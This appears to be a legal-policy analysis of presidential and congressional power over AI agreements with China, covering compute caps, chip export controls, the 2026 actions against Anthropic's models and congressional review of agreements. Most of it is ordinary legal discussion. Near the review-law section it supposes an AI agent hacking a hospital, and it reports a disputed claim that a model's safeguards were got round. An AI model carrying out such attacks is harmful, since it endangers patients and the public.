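A president who wanted a binding arms limit without Congress would probably start with the opening words of § 2573(b), which prohibit action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act". The president could claim to be acting under the Constitution alone, not under any Act. Read literally, the statute would then not apply to a sole executive agreement.

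The provision's history makes this reading hard to defend. Even the Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) states that Congress had meant to prevent the President "from acting on his own" in limiting arms. The Congressional Research Service also describes the provision as prohibiting such agreements.

If it is a prohibition, a president who ignored it would be at Jackson's lowest ebb and would have to show that the Constitution gives the President exclusive power over arms limits. The Supreme Court appears to have accepted such a claim against a foreign policy statute only once, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had ordered the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem if they asked. The Court struck down the requirement because only the President may decide which foreign states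 and territorial claims to recognise. It called the holding narrow and said the President remains subject to "the ordinary controls and checks of Congress" in foreign affairs.

The President would find it much harder to establish an exclusive power over the size of the arsenal, because the Constitution gives Congress the powers to declare war, raise armies and provide for the common defence. The statute therefore probably binds the President.

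A court might never say so, however. Judges often refuse to hear disputes between the President and Congress over foreign affairs, either because they consider the issue a political question or because the plaintiff hasn't suffered the kind of injury required to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* examines a similar statute, which restricts a president's power to withdraw the country from NATO, and concludes that such a law could affect both a court's willingness to hear a challenge and its view of the President's action. The same should be true of § 2573(b), though the evidence shows only that such a law could have these effects.

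### How SALT I went through Congress

The closest precedent for a binding limit on military AI dates from 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon signed two arms agreements with the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and Nixon sent it to the Senate as an Article II treaty. In the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, usually known as SALT I, both sides agreed not to start building more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July or convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. They also accepted limits on missile submarines.

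Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement to both houses, and Congress approved it by joint resolution, which has the force of law and does not need a two-thirds vote. Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September, and the agreement took effect on 3 October. This binding limit on the most dangerous weapons of the day took about four months to pass.

The two governments agreed to a standstill in the meantime, so that neither would build missiles it was about to give up. Because this limited American arms before Congress had approved anything, Nixon's lawyers had to explain why it did not violate the 1961 statute. They conceded that someone could make "a technical argument to the contrary". But they reasoned that the President was asking Congress for approval, and that countries that sign an agreement should not undermine it before it takes effect. This argument is sensible, but it stretches the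 statute's words and works only while approval is genuinely pending.

The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States’ Obligations* (1996) later relied on SALT I to argue that Congress can approve arms agreements by ordinary law. It also cited agreements from 1975 and 1981 under which Americans helped monitor and keep the peace between Egypt and Israel in the Sinai. The department has an interest in this conclusion because it saves presidents from needing 67 Senate votes. But § 2573(b) lists legislation as an alternative to a treaty, so the conclusion is hard to dispute for arms limits.

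Presidents have seldom used the option. A State Department lawyer noted in 1988 that, with one exception, the significant arms control agreements of the preceding decades had all gone to the Senate as treaties. The reasons seem more political than legal. *The U.S. Legal Approach to Arms Control* (Ladha, 2012) compares treaties, executive agreements, non-binding pledges and unilateral steps, and concludes that domestic politics generally drives the legal form. A president would probably choose the form of an AI agreement based on the votes available, then have lawyers justify the choice.

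### Which routes are open for each commitment?

The table applies these rules to the four sample commitments. "Open" means that the law as it stands gives little reason for doubt.

| Commitment | Political commitment | Sole executive agreement | Congressional-executive agreement | Article II treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: incident channel | Open | Open | Open but unnecessary | Open but unnecessary |
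| B: human-control pledge | Open | Probably open for nuclear use; doubtful for a broad rule on "major" action | Open | Open |
| C: cap on autonomous weapons | Probably open | Very doubtful, because of § 2573(b) | Open; SALT I is the model | Open |
| D: cap on private compute | Open, but without force against companies | Very doubtful, because Congress regulates commerce | Open | Open, probably with implementing legislation |

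#### The incident channel

The United States set up the 1963 Moscow hotline through a binding agreement that never went to the Senate. An AI incident channel would be very similar, so the President could almost certainly create one the same way. It would limit no weapons and regulate no companies, and its staff would work for the President. Even Ramsey's narrow view should allow it, since an agreement to exchange warnings is among the most modest kinds of international agreement. The Case-Zablocki Act, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, would require the Secretary of State to report the text to Congress, but Congress would not need to approve it.

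The President could promise to share only information the government has. If the agreement also required notice of large training runs, as Ruhl has suggested, the government would need a way to make companies disclose them. The channel would then begin to raise the same difficulties as a cap on compute.

#### The human-control pledge

The executive branch would have a strong argument that the President alone can make a binding promise that only humans will decide to use nuclear weapons. The promise would not remove any weapons, it concerns how the Commander in Chief gives orders, and it matches a policy the Pentagon had already adopted. Presidents also reached unwritten understandings with Moscow without the Senate on a pause in nuclear testing, from 1958 to 1961, and on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, from 1963 to 1967. On the narrow view of presidential power, a legal duty about nuclear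 weapons is too important for one person to accept. No court has decided between these positions.

The second half of the pledge, on major military action, is riskier. Suppose a large attack gives a Navy missile-defense system only a few seconds to respond. If a binding agreement required a human decision for each "major" action, the Navy might have to turn off the system's automatic mode just when it was most useful. The agreement would then limit armaments in a militarily significant way, and § 2573(b) would probably require Congress or the Senate to approve it. An exception for defensive systems would remove most of that problem.

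None of this prevents the President from making a political commitment. Nothing in Bessent's remarks on the Shenzhen understanding, as reported in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), suggests that the two presidents meant to create a legal duty. If they did not, Trump did not need approval from Congress or anyone else.

#### The cap on autonomous weapons

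Congress wrote § 2573(b) for commitments such as a binding cap on autonomous weapons. Suppose the two countries agreed on a ceiling of 10,000 autonomous attack drones each, and the Pentagon planned to buy 50,000. The limit would be militarily significant under any ordinary reading of the words, so the President would need a treaty or an Act of Congress. If the Pentagon instead had 2,000 drones and no plans for more than 5,000, the President's lawyers might call the ceiling insignificant, but critics would answer that it still matters because the Pentagon's plans could change.

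The SALT I model looks the most practical for such a cap. The President would sign the agreement, ask both houses for a joint resolution and observe a standstill while they debated. If the resolution lacked the votes to pass, the President could still follow the example of SALT II and announce that the United States would stay under the cap as long as China did.

Even that promise could be difficult to keep if Congress funded more weapons than it allowed. In 1972 the Justice Department thought the President could refuse to spend money Congress had voted for weapons if spending it would conflict with the President's military and diplomatic powers. Two years later Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act, which restricts such refusals. If Congress voted money for 50,000 drones, a president who had promised to stop at 10,000 would face a budget dispute with Congress.

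#### The cap on private compute

Section 2573(b) probably does not cover a limit on what companies may train, because their computers are not armaments of the United States, unless the limit also applies to the Pentagon's own training runs. But avoiding the arms statute does not help the President much, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign and interstate commerce.

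In the nearest case, *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement meant to protect prices by keeping foreign potatoes off American dinner tables. The court reasoned that the power to regulate foreign commerce does not come with the President's office. The Congressional Research Service warns against reading too much into this. The government had also ignored a procedure that Congress had laid down, and the Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds. Still, the case points against the President, because an order about what an American company may do with its own computers in Texas is further from diplomacy than a rule about imports at the border. Under *Medellín*, the President also cannot alone turn an international promise into domestic law.

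Most of these doubts disappear if Congress supports the agreement. Both houses could approve the cap and write it into law in a single Act. An Article II treaty would also work, although it would probably need implementing legislation, which the House would have to pass too. Three Supreme Court justices suggested in 2014 that treaties may not deal with purely domestic affairs, but a reciprocal limit with China is hardly a purely domestic affair, and a majority of the Court has never adopted their view.

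Even Congress could not approve everything in the most ambitious drafts, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. A cap on chips in a training run seems safe from a constitutional challenge. The ban on certain AI research in Scher and colleagues' draft is more open to one, because researchers would argue that a ban on publishing their ideas violates their freedom of speech.

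Recent administrations have made trade deals without Congress's approval, relying partly on powers that Congress had delegated for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service calls these "hybrid" agreements and treats their legality as unsettled. A president who lacks the votes in Congress for a compute cap could make the same kind of argument, if an existing statute gives the President enough control over AI companies.

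The other way is to ask the companies to accept limits voluntarily. Around 1970, foreign steelmakers promised the US government to limit their exports to the United States, on the understanding that it would not impose mandatory limits. Consumers sued, and in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974) a federal appeals court upheld the arrangement because nobody could enforce it. One judge dissented, calling the promises bargained agreements that intruded on a field Congress had already regulated. If the handful of American companies that train frontier models made similar written promises to the White House, the President could offer Beijing a political commitment based on them, though a company that later broke its promise would not be breaking the law.

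## Can the President make companies comply and ease chip controls?

If the President alone made a binding promise to China to cap training runs, American companies could probably exceed the cap without breaking the law. They would not be parties to the agreement, and under *Medellín* the President cannot turn it into domestic law without Congress. Courts punish companies for violating statutes, or regulations that rest on statutes. To enforce the cap, the President would therefore need new implementing legislation or an existing law that gives the government enough power over AI companies.

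*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) goes through older laws one by one to see whether the government could use them to license AI chips, the training of frontier models and the release of those models. Its short answer for a complete licensing system is "no". That answer is more convincing because the paper deliberately included far-fetched powers.

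A statute for a compute cap would have to forbid training above a threshold without a permit, name the agency that issues permits and set penalties. It would also have to give officials access to private data centres, and give Chinese inspectors access if the agreement provided for them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest nuclear regulation as one example to follow. A reactor's owner needs one permit to build it and another to run it, and an AI company could likewise need one permit to train a model and another to release it. Mark and Scher fear that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, so Congress might have to give the agency a faster procedure.

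Two members of the House published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*, the bill would make developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to audits. Those duties would help officials learn about large training runs, but a cap would also need an outright prohibition.

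### Export controls stop at the border

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main law behind the controls on AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, which define "export" broadly. For example, an engineer who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country.

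BIS can also restrict a single company's exports by sending it an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

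The law is broad, but it covers only technology that leaves the country or passes to a foreigner. A company that trains a model in Texas with American staff and keeps the files to itself exports nothing. Commerce could hinder that company by requiring a licence for any foreign engineer who handles its models, but the company could still train a model of any size.

### Emergency powers after the tariff case

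The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American economic sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least largely from abroad. The President may then "regulate", "prohibit" or otherwise control transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

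President Trump used this law in 2025 to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Supreme Court struck them down six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), holding that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president to point to clear permission from Congress when claiming a power of vast economic importance. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case.

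The ruling does not rule out a compute cap under IEEPA, because the statute mentions prohibitions but not taxes. The obstacle is the statute's other conditions. To cap an American company's training on its own chips, the government would have to find a foreign interest in the property, perhaps a foreign shareholder's, and a threat from abroad. A president could cite China's AI programme as the threat, but the cap would restrict the American company. No earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA, which the majority treated as strong evidence that the power did not exist, and a cap on domestic training would be just as novel.

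In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) thought courts would probably not accept IEEPA as a basis even for a milder measure, compulsory government testing of new models. For the same reason, they dismissed the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president shut down some electronic devices in an emergency.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Unlike export controls, it plainly applies to business inside the United States. Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of private ones and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the national defence. Title VII lets the government collect information from companies. President Biden apparently relied on Title VII in his 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report large training runs and safety tests.

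Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that even this went too far, because the act exists to secure supplies of critical goods and presidents have mostly used it for that purpose. Bullock and colleagues find the objection weak, because they consider safety testing as much a part of making a product as moulding its parts. Their argument is stronger on reporting, since the act leaves demands for information to the President's "discretion".

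The President's authority to cap companies' compute is less clear. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the President could in theory use Title I of the Defense Production Act to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met the government's conditions. The wording of Title I might allow this, and a cap on each company's compute could be one of the conditions. But Bullock and colleagues call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used Title I to increase production of masks and ventilators, never to limit production.

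The act may be more useful for a voluntary cap. Rival companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk an antitrust suit. Section 708 protects them if the President has approved the agreement, and Bullock and colleagues mention an agreed pace for larger training runs as one possible use. Such an agreement would strengthen the written promises on which a president could base a political commitment to Beijing, though a company could still refuse to sign.

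The act also expires unless Congress renews it. Congress let it lapse shortly before the Gulf War, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

### Government contracts

The government can put conditions in its contracts, so it could refuse to buy AI from a company that trains models above the cap, but this works only on companies that want its business. In early 2026, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. Raul (2026), who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, criticizes the government's conduct in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*. The dispute shows both how much pressure a large customer can apply and the limits of that pressure, since Anthropic sued the department and went on to release more powerful models.

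### How far the government went in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides, partly from classified tests of hacking ability, which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The scheme is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House wrote on social media that it was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

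Ten days later Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the two sides' disagreement about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed a few minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the ban on Mythos. Four days later it wrote that a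 licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

#### Is using a model an export?

The letter's legal basis was questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two grounds. One is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but Commerce used it to shut out all foreigners, including Canadians.

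It is also doubtful that a customer who types a question into a chatbot receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the customer never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the export laws, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce's best answer is probably that foreign rivals can use remote access for distillation. But the regulations exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

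An American software company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the question.

#### Licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now licenses frontier models without any law authorizing it to. Its main evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, and the news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a general release. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of this administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.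 It wants Congress to put the power into law, with requirements for disclosure and court review.

The administration gave its fullest explanation in July, before the Center published its charge. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter followed the government's own evaluation of the risks and did not need the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application gets. Asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026).

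That reply supports the Center's charge more than it rebuts it, because a scheme is hardly voluntary if the government threatens companies that stay out. A president might use the same threat to hold companies to a compute cap for a while. But the June letter restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training a larger one. Beijing would also have to trust a cap that depended on companies' reluctance to sue.

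### How a compute cap would fare in court

Suppose the President signed an agreement with China and told the Commerce Department to bar American companies from training models above the agreed limit. A company that had already bought the chips for a larger model would have good reason to sue.

Its best argument would be that no statute allows the order. *Learning Resources* would support that argument. Even Mark and Scher, who favour strict rules on AI, expect the major questions doctrine to force the government to go back to Congress for authority.

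The government would answer that the cap carries out an agreement with a foreign power. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, would have exempted foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. Roberts accepted that the President has some independent powers in foreign affairs, but he refused to make that exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. Three justices might therefore be open to the government's argument. It would be hard to find the two more it needs, because Congress also regulates commerce inside the country.

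Property claims would be weaker. Friedman notes that the laboratories and data centres are privately owned and that courts would hear the owners' objections. The Fifth Amendment makes the government pay for property it takes, but a rule that limits one use of property is often not a taking, even if it costs the owner money. A company under a cap would keep its chips and could use them to serve customers. Its claim for compensation would be much stronger if the agreement made it move its chips abroad or destroy them, as Plan A might. Mark and Scher consider due process objections minor, but they advise Congress to say exactly when a developer gains a right to train. Otherwise, a company would have a plausible complaint if officials revoked its permit halfway through a training run.

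The cap itself seems fairly likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a permit system with proper procedures. But the law is unsettled. In the 1990s a federal district court held that the export licensing rules restricted the speech of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, but the case never reached the Supreme Court.

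Secrecy rules for AI research would face a much harder test. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

A clear Act of Congress would remove the argument about authority and leave the weaker ones. Without it, a mandatory cap would probably fail.

### What the President could offer China alone

Chips are different because Congress has already given the executive the power to control their export. Since 2025, the government has used that power both to tighten and to ease controls without a vote in Congress.

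| Date | Change | Form |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Ban on sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just within earlier limits | Administrative decision |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Administrative decision |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of new controls on affiliates of blacklisted firms | Notice |
| December 2025 | Plan to allow sales of the much stronger H200 | Announcement |
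| January 2026 | H200 applications for China judged case by case | Final rule |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms | Interim final rule |

A single sentence in the Federal Register (2025) notice suspended the new controls until 9 November 2026. The suspension began in November 2025, within two weeks of Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea.

The change on the H200 was larger. Until January 2026, officials presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. According to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), the seller must certify that its Chinese customers screen their own users to keep the military out, and shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of that chip's US sales. China could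 still buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what its own factories were expected to produce in 2026.

The November 2026 rule tightened chip controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. This rule looks legally stronger than the June letter because it applies to the chip itself, which is plainly an export, and so avoids the question of whether remote use is also an export.

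The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026). The Treasury, Bessent's department, leads the AI talks with Beijing, so the department running the talks also helps write the chip rules that Beijing wants changed. Washington kept chips off the agenda in September, but it would not need a new negotiator to add them.

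#### Why loosening is easier than capping

The President has clear authority from Congress to ease chip controls, which the executive branch itself imposed. Officials can approve more licences, rewrite a rule or stop enforcing one, as they did with a Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. They can also refrain from adding restrictions. By July 2026, BIS had added no company to its export blacklist for nine months, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures cited by S&P Global.

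Easing chip controls is also less likely to draw lawsuits than capping compute. A cap injures rich companies that can afford to sue, while a new export licence benefits Nvidia, and a critic who thinks the sale endangers the country would struggle to show that it harmed them personally. A president could therefore make the "chips for safety" trade that Singer rejects, and carry out the American side alone unless Congress changed the law.

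The President has less freedom to charge for the chips. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* objects that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that ECRA forbids fees for export licences. Both objections are strong, but the companies that paid also wanted the deal. The later H200 policy came with a 25% tariff instead, and critics also question whether that is lawful.

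An export licence also achieves little if China does not want the chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy them. It cited security, though Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for something better. When the H200 became available that December, Beijing told its technology companies to pause their orders. It later approved some purchases, reportedly on condition that the buyers also took Chinese chips.

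## What can Congress demand, review or block?

Congress can demand the text of most agreements the President makes with China, but it has no general power to reject one. To stop an agreement, it would have to pass a law, probably over the President's veto. It has more control over what the President can offer Beijing, because the President's power to license chip exports comes from Congress. In December 2026, Congress was close to taking part of that power back.

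### What the President must report

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally covered only binding agreements. The Secretary of State had to send each one to Congress within 60 days of its entry into force, unless it had gone to the Senate as a treaty. Presidents could avoid this requirement by making a political commitment instead, and they did so increasingly often.

Congress amended the act in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of State must now send the leaders and foreign relations committees of both houses a monthly list, with texts, of the agreements that the United States signed or otherwise finalised in the previous month. The list includes agreements that have not yet entered into force, so Congress can object before they bind the country. The Secretary must also describe the legal authority for each agreement. The State Department must publish this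 information within 120 days of the agreement taking effect.

The amendment also added some political commitments, which it calls "qualifying non-binding instruments". A non-binding instrument qualifies in either of two ways:

- It "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy.
- The chair or the most senior minority member of either foreign relations committee has written to the Secretary about it.

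Under the State Department's regulation, officials judge an instrument's significance partly by how important it is to relations with another country, whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. They also consider whether it affects Americans' rights or requires a change in the law.

#### Do the 2026 understandings count?

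The September plan for a dialogue and an incident channel probably meets the test of significance. It changes no American's rights and needs no new law, but it is important to relations with China, and members of Congress were interested in it before the summit. On 18 September, 29 House Democrats asked the administration to open AI talks with China and set up a crisis channel, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

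It is less clear that there is an "instrument" to send. The White House published a fact sheet that covered other subjects besides AI. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists opposition to tolls on international waterways among them. The State Department could argue that the two leaders reached an understanding, which each side then described separately. The near-identical American and Chinese passages weaken that argument because they suggest officials had agreed on a common text. If they had, Congress should receive that text.

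The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is more likely to fall outside the act, which requires officials to put a binding oral agreement into writing but has no such rule for an oral political commitment. The Congressional Research Service thinks courts might treat the omission as deliberate, and suggests that Congress clarify the law.

Non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are also exempt. This exemption could cover a written version of the Shenzhen pledge and the planned military memorandum on crisis communications. It does not extend to the Treasury, which leads the AI talks.

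| Understanding | Form | Must the Secretary report it? |
|---|---|---|
| SI Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Matching passages in two governments' texts | Probably, if officials settled a common text |
| Human control of military decisions, November 2026 | Spoken, as Bessent described it | Probably not |
| Military memorandum on crisis communications | Planned | Yes if binding; probably not if non-binding |
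| A future signed, binding incident agreement | None yet | Yes |

No submission to Congress on any of these is publicly known. That is weak evidence that the administration withheld one, because Congress sees the reports before the public does. If the September plan took effect on 25 September, the State Department has until 23 January 2027 to publish it.

The senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can remove most of the doubt about an arrangement's significance by requesting it in a letter to the Secretary of State. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this procedure to request the government's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people deported from the United States. The Secretary sent the texts the following month. Gregory Meeks, who led the House Democrats' letter on AI, holds the equivalent post on the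 House committee and addressed the letter partly to the Secretary of State. But the letter urged the administration to start talks and did not ask for a text, so it is hard to treat as a request under the act. The administration would find it much harder to refuse a second letter that named the September plan.

Congress would learn what the two governments had promised, but perhaps little about the President's legal reasoning. In every report on a non-binding instrument published up to October 2025, the State Department cited the same general authority to represent the nation in foreign affairs. The act also gives Congress no vote.

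### A waiting period and a vote

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 gave Congress a vote on a single agreement. President Barack Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and planned to make the deal without Congress. The act required him to send Congress any such agreement within five days of reaching it, whatever its form and whether or not it was legally binding.

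While Congress reviewed the Iran nuclear deal, Obama could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed. The review period was 60 days instead of the usual 30 because the deal reached Congress in the summer of 2015. If both houses passed a resolution of disapproval, the ban on lifting sanctions would continue for up to 12 days while the President decided whether to veto the resolution, and for 10 more days after a veto. If Congress overrode the veto, the President could not lift those sanctions.

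Obama did not have to veto the resolution disapproving the Iran nuclear deal because it never passed the Senate. In September 2015, senators voted 58 to 42 in favor of ending debate on it, two votes short of the 60 needed. The House voted 269 to 162 against a separate resolution approving the deal, but that vote had no effect on the deal.

#### The 2026 Iran deal

President Trump began a war with Iran on 28 February 2026 without asking Congress, and later announced a deal to end it. *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs*, written before the text was public, describes the deal as a memorandum of understanding about a page and a half long. Vice President JD Vance called it a "very general document". Trump reached the deal with almost no involvement from Congress, where majorities had voted against the war but failed to stop it.

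The 2015 act was still available, but it applied only if the memorandum was an agreement "relating to the nuclear program of Iran". A short text about ending a war might mention nuclear matters only in passing. According to the commentary, even if the act did apply, it would delay any sanctions relief by at most 60 days, and Congress had no realistic chance of reaching the two-thirds majorities needed to block the deal. The commentary blames this weakness on a long decline in Congress's role in foreign policy. Its tone is strongly critical of Trump, but Congress would need the same majorities under any president.

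#### A review law for AI

Suppose Congress passed a similar law for AI agreements with China, and the two presidents then agreed that Washington would license more chips in return for safety tests of Chinese models. The President would have to send Congress the terms within five days, and the Commerce Department could not issue the extra licences for 30 days. If both houses passed a resolution of disapproval, the President could veto it. With every member voting, 34 senators or 146 representatives could sustain the veto, whereas the same deal submitted as a treaty would need 67 senators to approve it.

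| Decision, if every member votes | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to an Article II treaty | No vote | 67 |
| Approve an agreement by ordinary law | 218 | 51 to pass, usually after 60 vote to end debate |
| Disapprove an agreement under a review law | 218 | 51 to pass, usually after 60 vote to end debate |
| Override a veto | 290 | 67 |

A review law would still force the President to disclose the terms and defend them for a month, which would be an improvement on a fact sheet. But the 2015 act gave Congress leverage because Obama had promised sanctions relief, which Congress could freeze. An incident channel needs no relief from sanctions or export controls, so the law would have to delay the channel itself. Few members would want to be responsible for that delay if an AI agent hacked a hospital in the meantime.

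The law would also have to cover political commitments explicitly, as the 2015 act did. Otherwise, the President could avoid it by choosing non-binding wording.

### Can Congress stop officials from talking to China?

Congress can refuse to fund contacts with a foreign government. It did so in 2011 at the urging of Frank Wolf, a Republican representative who chaired the subcommittee that funds science agencies. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" unless a later law specifically authorises it.

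The science office still took part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington that May. In September 2011 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, defended the decision. It argued that the Constitution gives the President exclusive authority over diplomacy, including the choice of who speaks for the country, so Congress could not use its control of spending to keep the President's chosen officials out of diplomatic talks.

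The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reached the opposite conclusion the next month. It found that the science office had broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided, by spending about $3,500 on the talks. It declined to judge whether the Wolf Amendment was constitutional, and treated it as valid because Congress had passed it, the President had signed it and no court had struck it down.

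No court has settled the dispute. The Supreme Court came close in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, where the government claimed "exclusive authority to conduct diplomatic relations". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court declined to rule on that claim because it did not need to. The Justice Department's argument is strongest for talks, which are central to diplomacy, and weaker for joint research or a shared testing programme, where officials would be spending public money on a project that Congress had decided not to fund.

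Congress has to repeat the restriction in each annual spending law to keep it in force, and has done so with changes. The fiscal year 2024 version also covered the National Space Council. It allowed contacts if the agency certified, after consulting the FBI, that they carried no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China and would not knowingly involve officials the United States had found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The agency had to send Congress the certification at least 30 days beforehand.

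The amendment in that form would have little effect on the SI Dialogue. The Treasury and the US Trade Representative lead the talks, and the amendment covers neither. It also doesn't cover CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The restriction would matter if the President wanted White House science advisers to join the talks, or if Congress extended it to other agencies. Extending it to the Treasury would revive the constitutional dispute of 2011, and far more than $3,500 would be at stake.

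#### The science and technology agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed a binding agreement on scientific cooperation between their countries in 1979. The two governments usually renewed it every five years. By 2023 many Republicans in Congress wanted it to end, because they thought China had used joint research to strengthen its armed forces. The Biden administration extended it twice, for six months each time, then let it lapse in August 2024 while negotiators worked on new terms.

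Members of Congress sought more say over renewing the US-China science and technology agreement. A House bill introduced in 2023 would have required the Secretary of State to notify Congress in advance and explain the risks. In December 2024 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, and several colleagues urged the Biden administration to leave the decision to President-elect Trump. The bill had not become law when officials signed a five-year extension on 13 December.

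The objections probably affected the agreement's terms, though they did not stop its signing. The new version covers basic research between government agencies, adds protections for researchers and data, and excludes critical and emerging technologies, among which the US government counts AI. American and Chinese testers therefore could not rely on it to compare frontier models and would need a separate agreement.

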